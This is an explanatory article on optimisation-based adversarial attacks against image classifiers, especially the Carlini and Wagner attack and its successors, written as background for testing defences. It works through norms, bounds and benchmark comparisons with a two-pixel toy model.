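# Optimisation-based adversarial attacks as tests of defences

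## What an attack on a classifier measures

An optimisation-based adversarial attack searches for a change to an input that makes a machine learning model fail. Researchers use such attacks mainly to test defences, which are ways of making models harder to fool. They search for inputs that still fool the defended model, and the outcome counts as evidence for or against the defence. Most attack methods were developed for image classifiers, where an attacker can alter the input by measured amounts and anyone can see at a glance whether the altered picture still shows the same thing.

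A classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The image is a list of numbers x, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with one number for each grey pixel or three for each coloured one. A neural network turns x into a list of scores z, one per class, called logits. The softmax function then divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are positive and add up to 1, and people read them as probabilities. The classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

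In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a well-known network of the time labelled correctly and altered each one almost invisibly until the network labelled it an ostrich. They called the results adversarial examples. The term covers any input altered so that a model mislabels it but a person would not.

These inputs are strange because ordinary damage causes far fewer errors by comparison. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet the network still got 51% right. Changes found by optimisation, about a sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to zero. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) reports the same pattern for simulated weather, where light snowfall with optimised flakes causes more errors than heavy random snowfall. A tester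 who only samples random disturbances will therefore miss most of the errors that a search can find.

### The rules of an attack

An attacker who may change anything can always win, so a test needs rules, usually called a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

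The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific wrong label (a targeted attack). Making a network misclassify a cat is easier than making it label the cat "fire engine".

Most tests of defences assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the whole model, including its weights and gradients, and knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues justify this with a principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

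The attacker can add a change, δ, to the image, but its size can't exceed a distortion budget, ε. The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label reliably.

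### Why the answer depends on the norm

Researchers usually measure the size of a change with an Lp norm. For a change with entries δ₁ to δₙ, the formula is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The Lp norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute pixel changes when p = 1 and the straight-line distance between the original and altered images when p = 2. As p grows without limit, it approaches the largest single change, the L∞ norm. L0 counts the altered pixels, though it is not strictly a norm.

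A toy model shows how the smallest successful attack depends on the choice of norm. Suppose an image has two pixels, both with room to move, and an attacker changes them by d1 and d2. The model errs once 2·d1 + d2 reaches 1. L1 adds the sizes of the changes, so the smallest attack changes only the first pixel, which has twice the effect per unit, by 0.5. L∞ counts only the largest change, so the smallest attack changes both pixels by 1/3. Under L2, the smallest attack lies between these two and changes the pixels in proportion to their weights, by 0.4 and 0.2.

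The table adds a second model, which errs once 1.6·d1 + 1.6·d2 reaches 1.

| Norm | Cheapest successful change to the first model (d1, d2) | Its size | Smallest size for the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | (0.5, 0) | 1 pixel | 1 pixel |
| L1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| L2 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.447 | 0.442 |
| L∞ | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.333 | 0.313 |

The second model is more robust than the first in L1, less robust in L∞, and almost equally robust in L2, so which model is more robust depends on the norm.

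These numbers follow from a general rule that, for a linear boundary, the smallest change in a given norm equals the gap to the boundary divided by the size of the weights in a partner norm. L2 is its own partner, and L1 and L∞ are partners of each other. The first model's weights, 2 and 1, have an L2 size of √5, a sum of 3 and a maximum of 2, so the smallest changes are 1/√5 in L2, 1/3 in L∞ and 1/2 in L1. *DeepFool* (2015), an attack that looks for small changes, applies this rule repeatedly to a linear approximation of a network.

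None of these norms matches human perception very well. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use three of them because earlier work did, and decline to say which is best. Carlini and colleagues make only a modest case for using such norms. They concede that robustness to small Lp changes does not imply robustness to realistic threats, but think a model that fails the Lp test would almost certainly fail the realistic one too.

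### Two ways of putting the search

An attacker can look for the smallest change that causes an error. Writing y for the correct label, this minimum-norm attack has to

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Or the attacker can fix the budget and do as much damage as possible within it. This fixed-budget attack has to

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, with the same limits on the pixels.

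L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label.

In principle the two searches give the same information, because an image withstands a budget of ε exactly when its smallest damaging change is larger than ε. In the two-pixel example, an L∞ budget of 0.3 lets the attacker raise the sum to at most 0.9, and the model still classifies the image correctly. A budget of 0.35 allows a sum of 1.05, and the model misclassifies it. Minimum-norm results are summarised as an average or median distance, and fixed-budget results as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The distances for individual images contain more information, since robust accuracy at every budget can be calculated from them.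 Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that the conversion also works in reverse, because a method that can determine whether an image withstands any given budget can narrow down the smallest damaging change by repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets.

Both searches are hard in practice, so attacks solve a substitute problem instead. A condition such as C(x + δ) ≠ y is either true or false and has no slope to follow, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They minimised c·‖δ‖ plus the loss for a chosen target label, and searched for the value of the constant c that gave the smallest successful perturbation. The Carlini and Wagner attack refines this method.

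The fixed-budget search also makes a substitution, because it maximises loss in place of error, and a higher loss doesn't always mean a misclassification. Suppose there are three classes. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.34 to the correct class and 0.33 to each of the others, it is right, with a cross-entropy loss of 1.08. If it assigns 0.45 to the correct class and 0.55 to one of the others, it is wrong, with a loss of 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first point, which is correctly classified, over the second.

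### From one gradient step to many

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed the simplest fixed-budget attack, the fast gradient sign method. The reasoning starts from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If each value may change by at most ε, an attacker shifts the score most by changing every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε·m·n for n values with an average absolute weight of m. The shift therefore grows with the number of values, even though none changes by more than ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

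A neural network is not linear, but over short distances it may be close. So the attacker computes the loss for the correct label, computes the gradient of that loss with respect to each pixel (how fast the loss rises as the pixel brightens), keeps only the signs, and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

On the two-pixel model, both signs are positive, so the method changes the input by (ε, ε). This causes an error at ε = 1/3, which is the smallest L∞ change that can do so. The method is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and their attack raised that rate to 99% with ε = 0.25. A maxout network, which is nonlinear, was trained on all ten digits and misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

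When the loss is curved, the single step can be badly wrong, because the gradient at the original image may differ greatly from the gradient a distance ε away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The L∞ version that Mądry and colleagues made standard works as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
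3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of its allowance, and keep all pixels between 0 and 1.
5. Go back to step 2 for a set number of rounds. Then, if time allows, start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round is

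xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

In the two-pixel model with ε = 0.34 and α = 0.1, an attack that starts, for simplicity, from no change moves to (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3). The next step would reach (0.4, 0.4), but the projection pulls it back to (0.34, 0.34), where 2·d1 + d2 is 1.02 and the model errs. With ε = 0.33, the sum never exceeds 0.99, however long the attack runs.

A search like this could easily get stuck on a local peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Their evidence also came from networks with usable gradients, and some defences leave a network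 without them.

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used ε = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and 20 steps for their hardest test. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) still use 8/255 as the standard ε and run 20 steps.

### Training against the attack

The same search can serve as a defence. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, chooses the network's weights θ to solve

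min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from attacked images. In each round the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the original images with the attacked ones, keeping the correct labels, and updates the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the attacked images as fixed during the update, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

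Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on an equal mixture of clean images and fast gradient sign images, which cut its error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that at large perturbation budgets, a network trained this way adapts to the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces and has no robustness against PGD. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn that a tester who uses only the attack from training is likely to overestimate the defence, even if that attack was the strongest known.

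Training against PGD also requires a larger network than ordinary classification does. Very small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class.

Mądry and colleagues describe a small adversarial loss as a guarantee that no permitted attack will succeed. This is correct when the loss is the true inner maximum. PGD only estimates that maximum, and it can underestimate it but not overestimate it.

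### Upper bounds and lower bounds

The true robust accuracy of a network, for a given test set, norm and budget, is the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error. Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on this figure, because an attack that fails on an image may have missed an adversarial example. When an attack succeeds, anyone can confirm the error by running the network on the altered image.

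The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Even the last figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack. Better searches keep finding adversarial examples that PGD misses. In one CIFAR-10 experiment in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), PGD found adversarial examples for 3,148 images, and a variant called Auto-PGD found them for all of those and for 194 more that a tester using only PGD would have counted as safe.

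When a minimum-norm attack errs, it also overestimates robustness. Suppose someone tests the two-pixel model with an attack that changes only the second pixel. It succeeds at d2 = 1, so the tester reports an L∞ robustness of 1, when the true value is 1/3. The attack's output doesn't reveal the mistake. Too few steps, a badly chosen loss or a defence that makes the gradients unreliable can each cause the same kind of overestimate.

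(The vocabulary can confuse. An attack gives a *lower* bound on the worst-case loss, and papers on training often put it that way. Lower loss means higher robustness, so the two statements agree.)

Certified defences give a lower bound on the true value. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer on a particular image. Interval bound propagation, one way to obtain a certificate, tracks the range of values that each unit in the network could take. In the two-pixel model with an L∞ budget of ε, each pixel's change lies between −ε and ε, so 2·d1 + d2 cannot exceed 3·ε, and the model is provably safe for any ε below 1/3. The best attack on this model gives the same threshold. In a deep network, the ranges widen from layer to layer and include combinations of values that no real image could cause, so the method fails to certify many safe images.

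Robust accuracy can be computed exactly for small networks. Tjeng and colleagues used the fact that a ReLU, the most common kind of unit, either passes its input on or outputs zero. They represented these two cases with a yes-or-no variable for each unit and gave the whole problem to an integer programming solver. For one classifier of handwritten digits, at an L∞ budget of 0.1, the solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest, so robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. Exact figures remain rare because the worst-case running time of such methods grows exponentially with the size of the network.

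*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) shows how wide the gap between the share of images proved safe and the share that survive attack can be on harder images. For a network trained to be certifiable on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier proved 35.84% of test images safe, and 36.69% survived AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, so the true value lies between these two figures. For an adversarially trained network of the same design, 41.99% survived, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe in 1,000 seconds each. The adversarially trained network is probably more robust, given how strong AutoAttack is, though nobody has shown this. It also classifies clean images more accurately, at 73.55% against 53.69%.

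A certificate covers only the images tested, in the chosen norm and budget, and as Carlini and colleagues observe, it proves nothing about new images. Most defences have no certificate. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes many advances in protecting machine learning systems as empirical, adopted because they appear to work. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample refutes a certificate but not a claim of 90% robust accuracy, which already allows for failures on one image in ten. Refuting that claim, they add, takes an attack that succeeds on many more images than the attack in the original test did.

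## How the Carlini and Wagner attack works

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test one defence, and other researchers soon used it on many more. Two years later, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) still ranked it the most effective white-box attack for the L2 norm. The attack is a targeted minimum-norm attack with three versions, for L2, L0 and L∞, and the L2 version is the core of the method.

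### A penalty in place of a rule

For an image x and a target label t, the attacker wants the smallest δ for which C(x + δ) = t. Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner replace that condition with a penalty. Their penalty, f, is positive while the classifier gives some other answer and zero or less once it answers t. The attack then has to

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

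The constant c sets how much distance the attack will accept for a given drop in the penalty. In place of cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner use the margin loss, which they calculate from the logits:

f(x′) = max( (largest logit among the other classes) − (logit of t), 0 ).

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 2 for "fire engine", and the attacker wants "fire engine". The penalty is 7 − 2 = 5. It falls as the gap between the "cat" and "fire engine" logits narrows, and reaches zero when they are equal. After that, only the distance term remains, and it pulls the image back towards the original, so the search settles at the boundary between the two labels.

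The two-pixel model shows the balance exactly. Let the correct class lead the wrong one by 1 − (2·d1 + d2) in logits, so that the lead disappears just where the model errs. The attack minimises

d1² + d2² + c·max(1 − 2·d1 − d2, 0).

While the lead is positive, a small increase in d1 increases the first term at a rate of 2·d1 and reduces the penalty at a rate of 2·c, so the two balance at d1 = c. Similarly, d2 = c/2. The sum 2·d1 + d2 is therefore 2.5·c, which reaches 1 only if c is at least 0.4. With c = 0.2, the search stops at (0.2, 0.1) and the model still classifies the input correctly. With c = 0.4, it stops at (0.4, 0.2), the smallest L2 change that causes an error. A larger c gives the same result for this model, because the penalty is already zero at the boundary and going further only adds distance.

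### Seven penalties compared

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses, and the margin loss performed best. They ran each one on 1,000 instances from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20 search steps to find c and 10,000 iterations of gradient descent at each step. They chose the target label in three ways: a random wrong label (average case), the wrong label easiest to reach (best case), and the wrong label hardest to reach (worst case). The table gives average-case results with one of the three methods they tried for keeping pixels in range.

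| Penalty | What it measures | Mean L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | Gap in probability between the strongest other class and the target, never below zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | A smoothed version of f2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | How far the target's probability falls short of one half | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | The logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
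| f6 | Gap in logits, never below zero (the margin loss) | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | A smoothed version of f6 | 3.53 | 100% |

The mean distances cover only successful attacks, which makes f2 look better than it is. Its mean of 3.22 leaves out the 56% of cases in which the attack failed. With a different method for keeping pixels in range, f2 succeeded on 74% of targets, but its mean distance rose to 15.06, compared with 3.41 for the margin loss.

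Carlini and Wagner report that the best penalty is better than the worst by a factor of three. The penalties that failed outright were f2, f3 and f4, which all use softmax probabilities. Cross-entropy always succeeded, at distances 25% to 29% greater than those of the margin loss, so the paper's figures don't quite support its claim that cross-entropy performed worst.

### Why no single c suits cross-entropy

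A penalty's effect on the image is c times its slope, so a constant c works throughout the search only if the slope stays roughly constant too. When the correct logit of a two-class classifier leads by 14, the correct label has a probability of about 0.9999992. As the lead shrinks from there, the cross-entropy of the correct label initially rises at a rate of one minus that probability, or about 0.0000008 per unit. At the boundary, where both probabilities are one half, the rate is 0.5, which is about 600,000 times as large. The margin loss has a slope of 1 at both points.

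Carlini and Wagner measured the penalty's average slope as about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary. The search then moves in whatever direction reduces the penalty fastest, regardless of the distance term, and ends further from the original image than necessary. For f4, which has the same problem, the average c that worked was around a million.

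Carlini and Wagner also examined why logits behave better. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The logarithm of the target's probability also changes fairly steadily, as its slope only falls from about 1 to one half on the way to the boundary. That may be why f5 came so close to the margin loss.

### Keeping pixels in range

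Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 for an image to be valid, and Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to enforce this. The first, projected descent, clips every pixel to that range after each step. This can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because clipping changes the image without updating the momentum. The second, clipped descent, leaves the pixels free but clips them inside the penalty. If a pixel drifts far past 1, the penalty's gradient for that pixel is zero, even when bringing it back would help.

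The third way is a change of variables. The attack searches over a new list of numbers w, which can take any value, and computes the altered image from them:

x′ = ½·(tanh(w) + 1).

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998. The slope of x′ with respect to w is 2·x′·(1 − x′), which becomes small near either end of the range but never reaches zero, so a pixel near the limit can still come back. The complete L2 attack is then to

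minimise ‖½·(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c·f(½·(tanh(w) + 1)),

with no limits on w.

With the margin loss and average-case targets, the mean distance was 3.47 for the tanh change of variables, 4.11 for clipped descent and 3.41 for projected descent. The attack's strength therefore does not come from the tanh formula, which is convenient because it lets the attacker use any optimiser. Carlini and Wagner use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts its step for each variable using a running record of past gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good adversarial examples but took longer.

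### Finding c, starting again and rounding

In a real network, c can be too large. When Carlini and Wagner varied it from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found examples farther from the original images. They use the smallest c that works, which they find by a modified binary search. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best possible c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

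The attack has to search for c again for every image, which is the main reason it takes so much computation. Rony and colleagues found that the attack's final values of c for handwritten digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than ordinary ones. Trying twenty values of c with 10,000 iterations each takes 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target, though Adam got within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time.

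Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum, where the objective is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall. To reduce this risk, the attack can restart from several random points around the original image, each no further from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the search treats these values as continuous, so the attack rounds its result at the end. Rounding can erase a change of less than half a unit, which matters more for this attack than for cruder ones because many of its changes are that small. If the rounded image no longer fools the classifier, a second search adjusts one pixel value at a time until the image fools it again. This second search never failed in Carlini and Wagner's experiments.

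### Asking for a wider margin

An adversarial example exactly on the boundary is fragile. The full penalty therefore has a confidence setting, κ:

f(x′) = max( (largest logit among the other classes) − (logit of t), −κ ).

With κ = 0, this is the same margin loss as before. With a larger κ, the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ.

In the two-pixel model, κ = 0.5 means that 2·d1 + d2 has to reach 1.5. Since the sum is 2.5·c, the attack needs c = 0.6 and returns (0.6, 0.3), at a distance of 0.671 instead of 0.447. With c = 0.5 it returns (0.5, 0.25), which the model misclassifies, but by a margin of only 0.25.

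A tester who wants the smallest change sets κ to 0. Higher values are useful for transfer, where an attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit-recognition networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked the first. The share of examples that also fooled the second rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at κ = 20. Reaching a similar share against a network trained with defensive distillation, the defence they had set out to test, required κ = 40.

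### The L0 and L∞ versions

Counting altered pixels gives no slope, since a pixel counts as one whether it changes a little or a lot. The L0 attack gets round this by running the L2 attack many times on a shrinking set of pixels:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributed, by multiplying its change by the slope of the penalty at that pixel.
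3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution to save time.
5. Stop when the L2 attack fails, and return the last change that worked.

On the two-pixel model, the first run gives (0.4, 0.2). The first pixel contributed 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the required 1 and the second contributed 0.2, so the attack freezes the second. The next run gives (0.5, 0). Freezing the first pixel as well would leave nothing to change, so the attack correctly answers one pixel. In a large image, the attack can freeze a pixel early that a better solution would have needed, so it ends with a set of pixels that it cannot shrink further, but that may not be the smallest possible. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change, instead of using the estimate in step 2, led to 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

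L∞ has a different problem. Its slope is zero for every pixel except the one with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the distance term pushes back only on the first, and the second is free to grow. A step later the second is the largest and the first is free, and the search swings between them without making progress. Carlini and Wagner replace the distance term with a charge on every change above a threshold τ:

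minimise c·f(x + δ) + the sum over all pixels of max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

The threshold τ starts at 1. Each time the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again. It stops at the first failure. For the two-pixel model, τ falls in ten steps to 0.349, where an attack is still possible. At the next value, 0.314, the largest possible sum is 0.94, so the attack fails. The result is between 0.333, the true minimum, and 0.349. Steps of this size can leave the answer up to 11% too high even if every search is perfect.

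Both versions find c more crudely than the L2 attack does, by starting from a very low value and doubling it until the attack succeeds.

### Against earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared each version with the best published attacks for its norm, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared the L0 version with JSMA, which starts with no altered pixels and adds them in pairs, and the L∞ version with the fast gradient sign method and an iterative form of it. They compared the L2 version with DeepFool, which cannot target a chosen label, so the L2 comparison uses the easiest target. The other rows of the table use random targets. Where an attack sometimes failed, the mean covers only its successes and the table gives the success rate.

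| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA, better of two versions | 45 | 58 | too slow to run |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞ | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

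(The L2 distances here are lower than those in the comparison of penalties, so the two tables shouldn't be read together.)

The new attacks succeeded every time. In one extreme case, changing the values in an ImageNet photograph by one unit out of 255 changed its label. The new attacks' advantage over earlier ones was large for L0 and small for L∞, where the iterative gradient sign method came close on CIFAR-10. For the easiest target, that method did better, with a mean distortion of 0.0078 against 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner state that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones.

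The lead over DeepFool may be partly due to Carlini and Wagner writing their own version of that attack. When Rony and colleagues ran a library version on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, DeepFool averaged 0.180 and the Carlini and Wagner attack 0.154, a far smaller gap than 0.85 to 0.17. On ImageNet, DeepFool did better, at 0.380 against 0.469, though it failed on 1.5% of images. It also failed on a quarter of the handwritten digits.

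### How near the attack comes to the true minimum

An attack that beats other attacks may still miss the smallest distortion that produces an adversarial example, so judging it in absolute terms requires knowing that minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, computed it with Reluplex, a program that can prove that a small network has no adversarial example within a given distance of an image. They started from the Carlini and Wagner attack's result and repeatedly halved the range in which the minimum could lie, until they knew it to within 0.001.

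Reluplex could handle only very small networks, so the researchers trained one with fewer than 100 hidden units, which still classified 97% of handwritten digits correctly. They attacked ten digits, targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, for a total of 90 attacks per norm. They then did the same with an adversarially trained copy of the network. Many of the proofs ran out of time.

| Network | Norm | Proofs completed | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, true minimum | Average gap |
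|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

For the ordinary network in L1, only six proofs finished, too few to support a conclusion. The experiment also left out L2, the norm of the main attack, because the program could not measure it.

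In many cases the attack missed by far more than the average, and the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than its result. If the attack did badly on a digit for one target label, it often did badly on that digit for others. Carlini, Katz and colleagues traced the worst cases to the first steps of gradient descent, which led away from the nearest adversarial example and into a poorer local minimum. A small push towards that example was enough for the attack to find it. The original attack's built-in remedy, random starting points, did not help much.

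Overestimating the distance to the nearest adversarial example matters less when comparing two networks, provided that the error affects both equally. On the 35 L∞ attacks for which both proofs finished, adversarial training increased the distance found by the attack by a factor of 4.3 (from 0.042 to 0.18) and the true distance by a factor of 4.2 (from 0.039 to 0.165). The proofs also showed that in seven cases adversarial training had made the nearest adversarial example closer.

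A later check, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), used many more images. Its solver, by Tjeng and colleagues, finds exact minimum distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. The paper reports true L∞ minima for most of a sample of about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, on 18 combinations of network and training method. It compares these minima with the closest adversarial example that six attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, found for each image. On average, that example was 4.1% further away than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% further on CIFAR-10. A linear relationship between the attack distances and the true ones accounted for over 99% of the variation, so a tester could correct for most of the error.

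These results are good, but they cover only a group of attacks on networks with at most 80,000 weights. A fast exact method for larger networks is unlikely, because the same paper proves that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given L∞ budget is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units. No efficient general solution is known for NP-complete problems.

### Faster successors

Most of the attack's running time goes into the search for c. Rony and colleagues removed c altogether. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), keeps a current radius ε and adjusts it with a yes-or-no test:

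1. Start from the original image with ε = 1.
2. If the current image fools the classifier, reduce ε by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, rescale it to length 1, and take a step along it.
4. Rescale the total change so that its L2 size is exactly ε, and clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds with shorter and shorter steps, and return the smallest change that worked.

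Cross-entropy does no harm here. Its slope still varies enormously, but the rescaling in step 3 keeps only the gradient's direction.

On the two-pixel model, the gradient always points along (2, 1), so only the radius changes. It rises to 1.05 in the first round and then shrinks by 5% a round until, after 17 rounds, it is 0.462. The next value, 0.439, is too small to cause an error, so the radius goes up again. Each pair of rounds, one down and one up, multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, and by round 43 it is 0.4473, compared with a true minimum of 0.4472.

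Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which they ran with nine values of c and up to 10,000 iterations for each value. The run times they reported are for 1,000 images.

| Dataset | Attack | Mean L2 distance | Gradient computations per image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 1.396 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN | 1.456 | 100 | 1.5 seconds |
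| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 0.154 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 0.150 | 100 | 5 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN | 0.383 | 100 | 10 minutes |

DDN failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images at 100 iterations and on none at 300. Its advantage in distance there is less certain than its advantage in speed, because Rony and colleagues used their own port of the Carlini and Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner had reported a mean distance of 0.32 against the same type of network, although on different images. When both attacks were limited to 100 iterations, Carlini and Wagner's often failed on hard targets. With the least likely label as the target on handwritten digits, it succeeded 31.7% of the time with a fixed c, while DDN succeeded every time.

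The speed made it practical to run a minimum-norm attack during adversarial training. A digit network trained this way kept 87.2% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5, compared with 67.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison favours the new network, because Mądry and colleagues had trained theirs to resist L∞ changes.

DDN works only in L2, because forcing every change to have size exactly ε hampers the search in other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to L0, L1, L2 and L∞ in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. Their attack, FMN, allows any change up to size ε, as PGD does. It also returns to the margin loss and starts from a better estimate of the radius, which is the current logit gap divided by the size of the gradient in the partner norm. In the two-pixel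 model that estimate is already exact. Later rounds raise or lower ε by a percentage that shrinks over time. A follow-up, *HO-FMN* (2024), tunes the attack's settings automatically and starts with no limit on ε, so that the first steps can search freely.

Pintor and colleagues gave every attack about 1,000 queries to the model per run and tuned the settings for each image. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the median L2 distances were 0.61 for FMN, 0.64 for DDN and 0.67 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. On the same group's digit network, they were 1.23, 1.71 and 4.22. At that budget, a tester using only the Carlini and Wagner attack, the oldest of the three, would have judged the digit network more than three times as robust as a tester using FMN would have. More computing time closes only part of this gap, since Rony and colleagues had run the Carlini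 and Wagner attack at full length on that network and got a median of 2.11.

DDN took less time per query than FMN and found smaller changes on a digit network trained to be certifiable (0.79 against 0.94). Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that FMN clearly beats its rivals only in L0 and L1. They suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images make it less effective on some robust networks.

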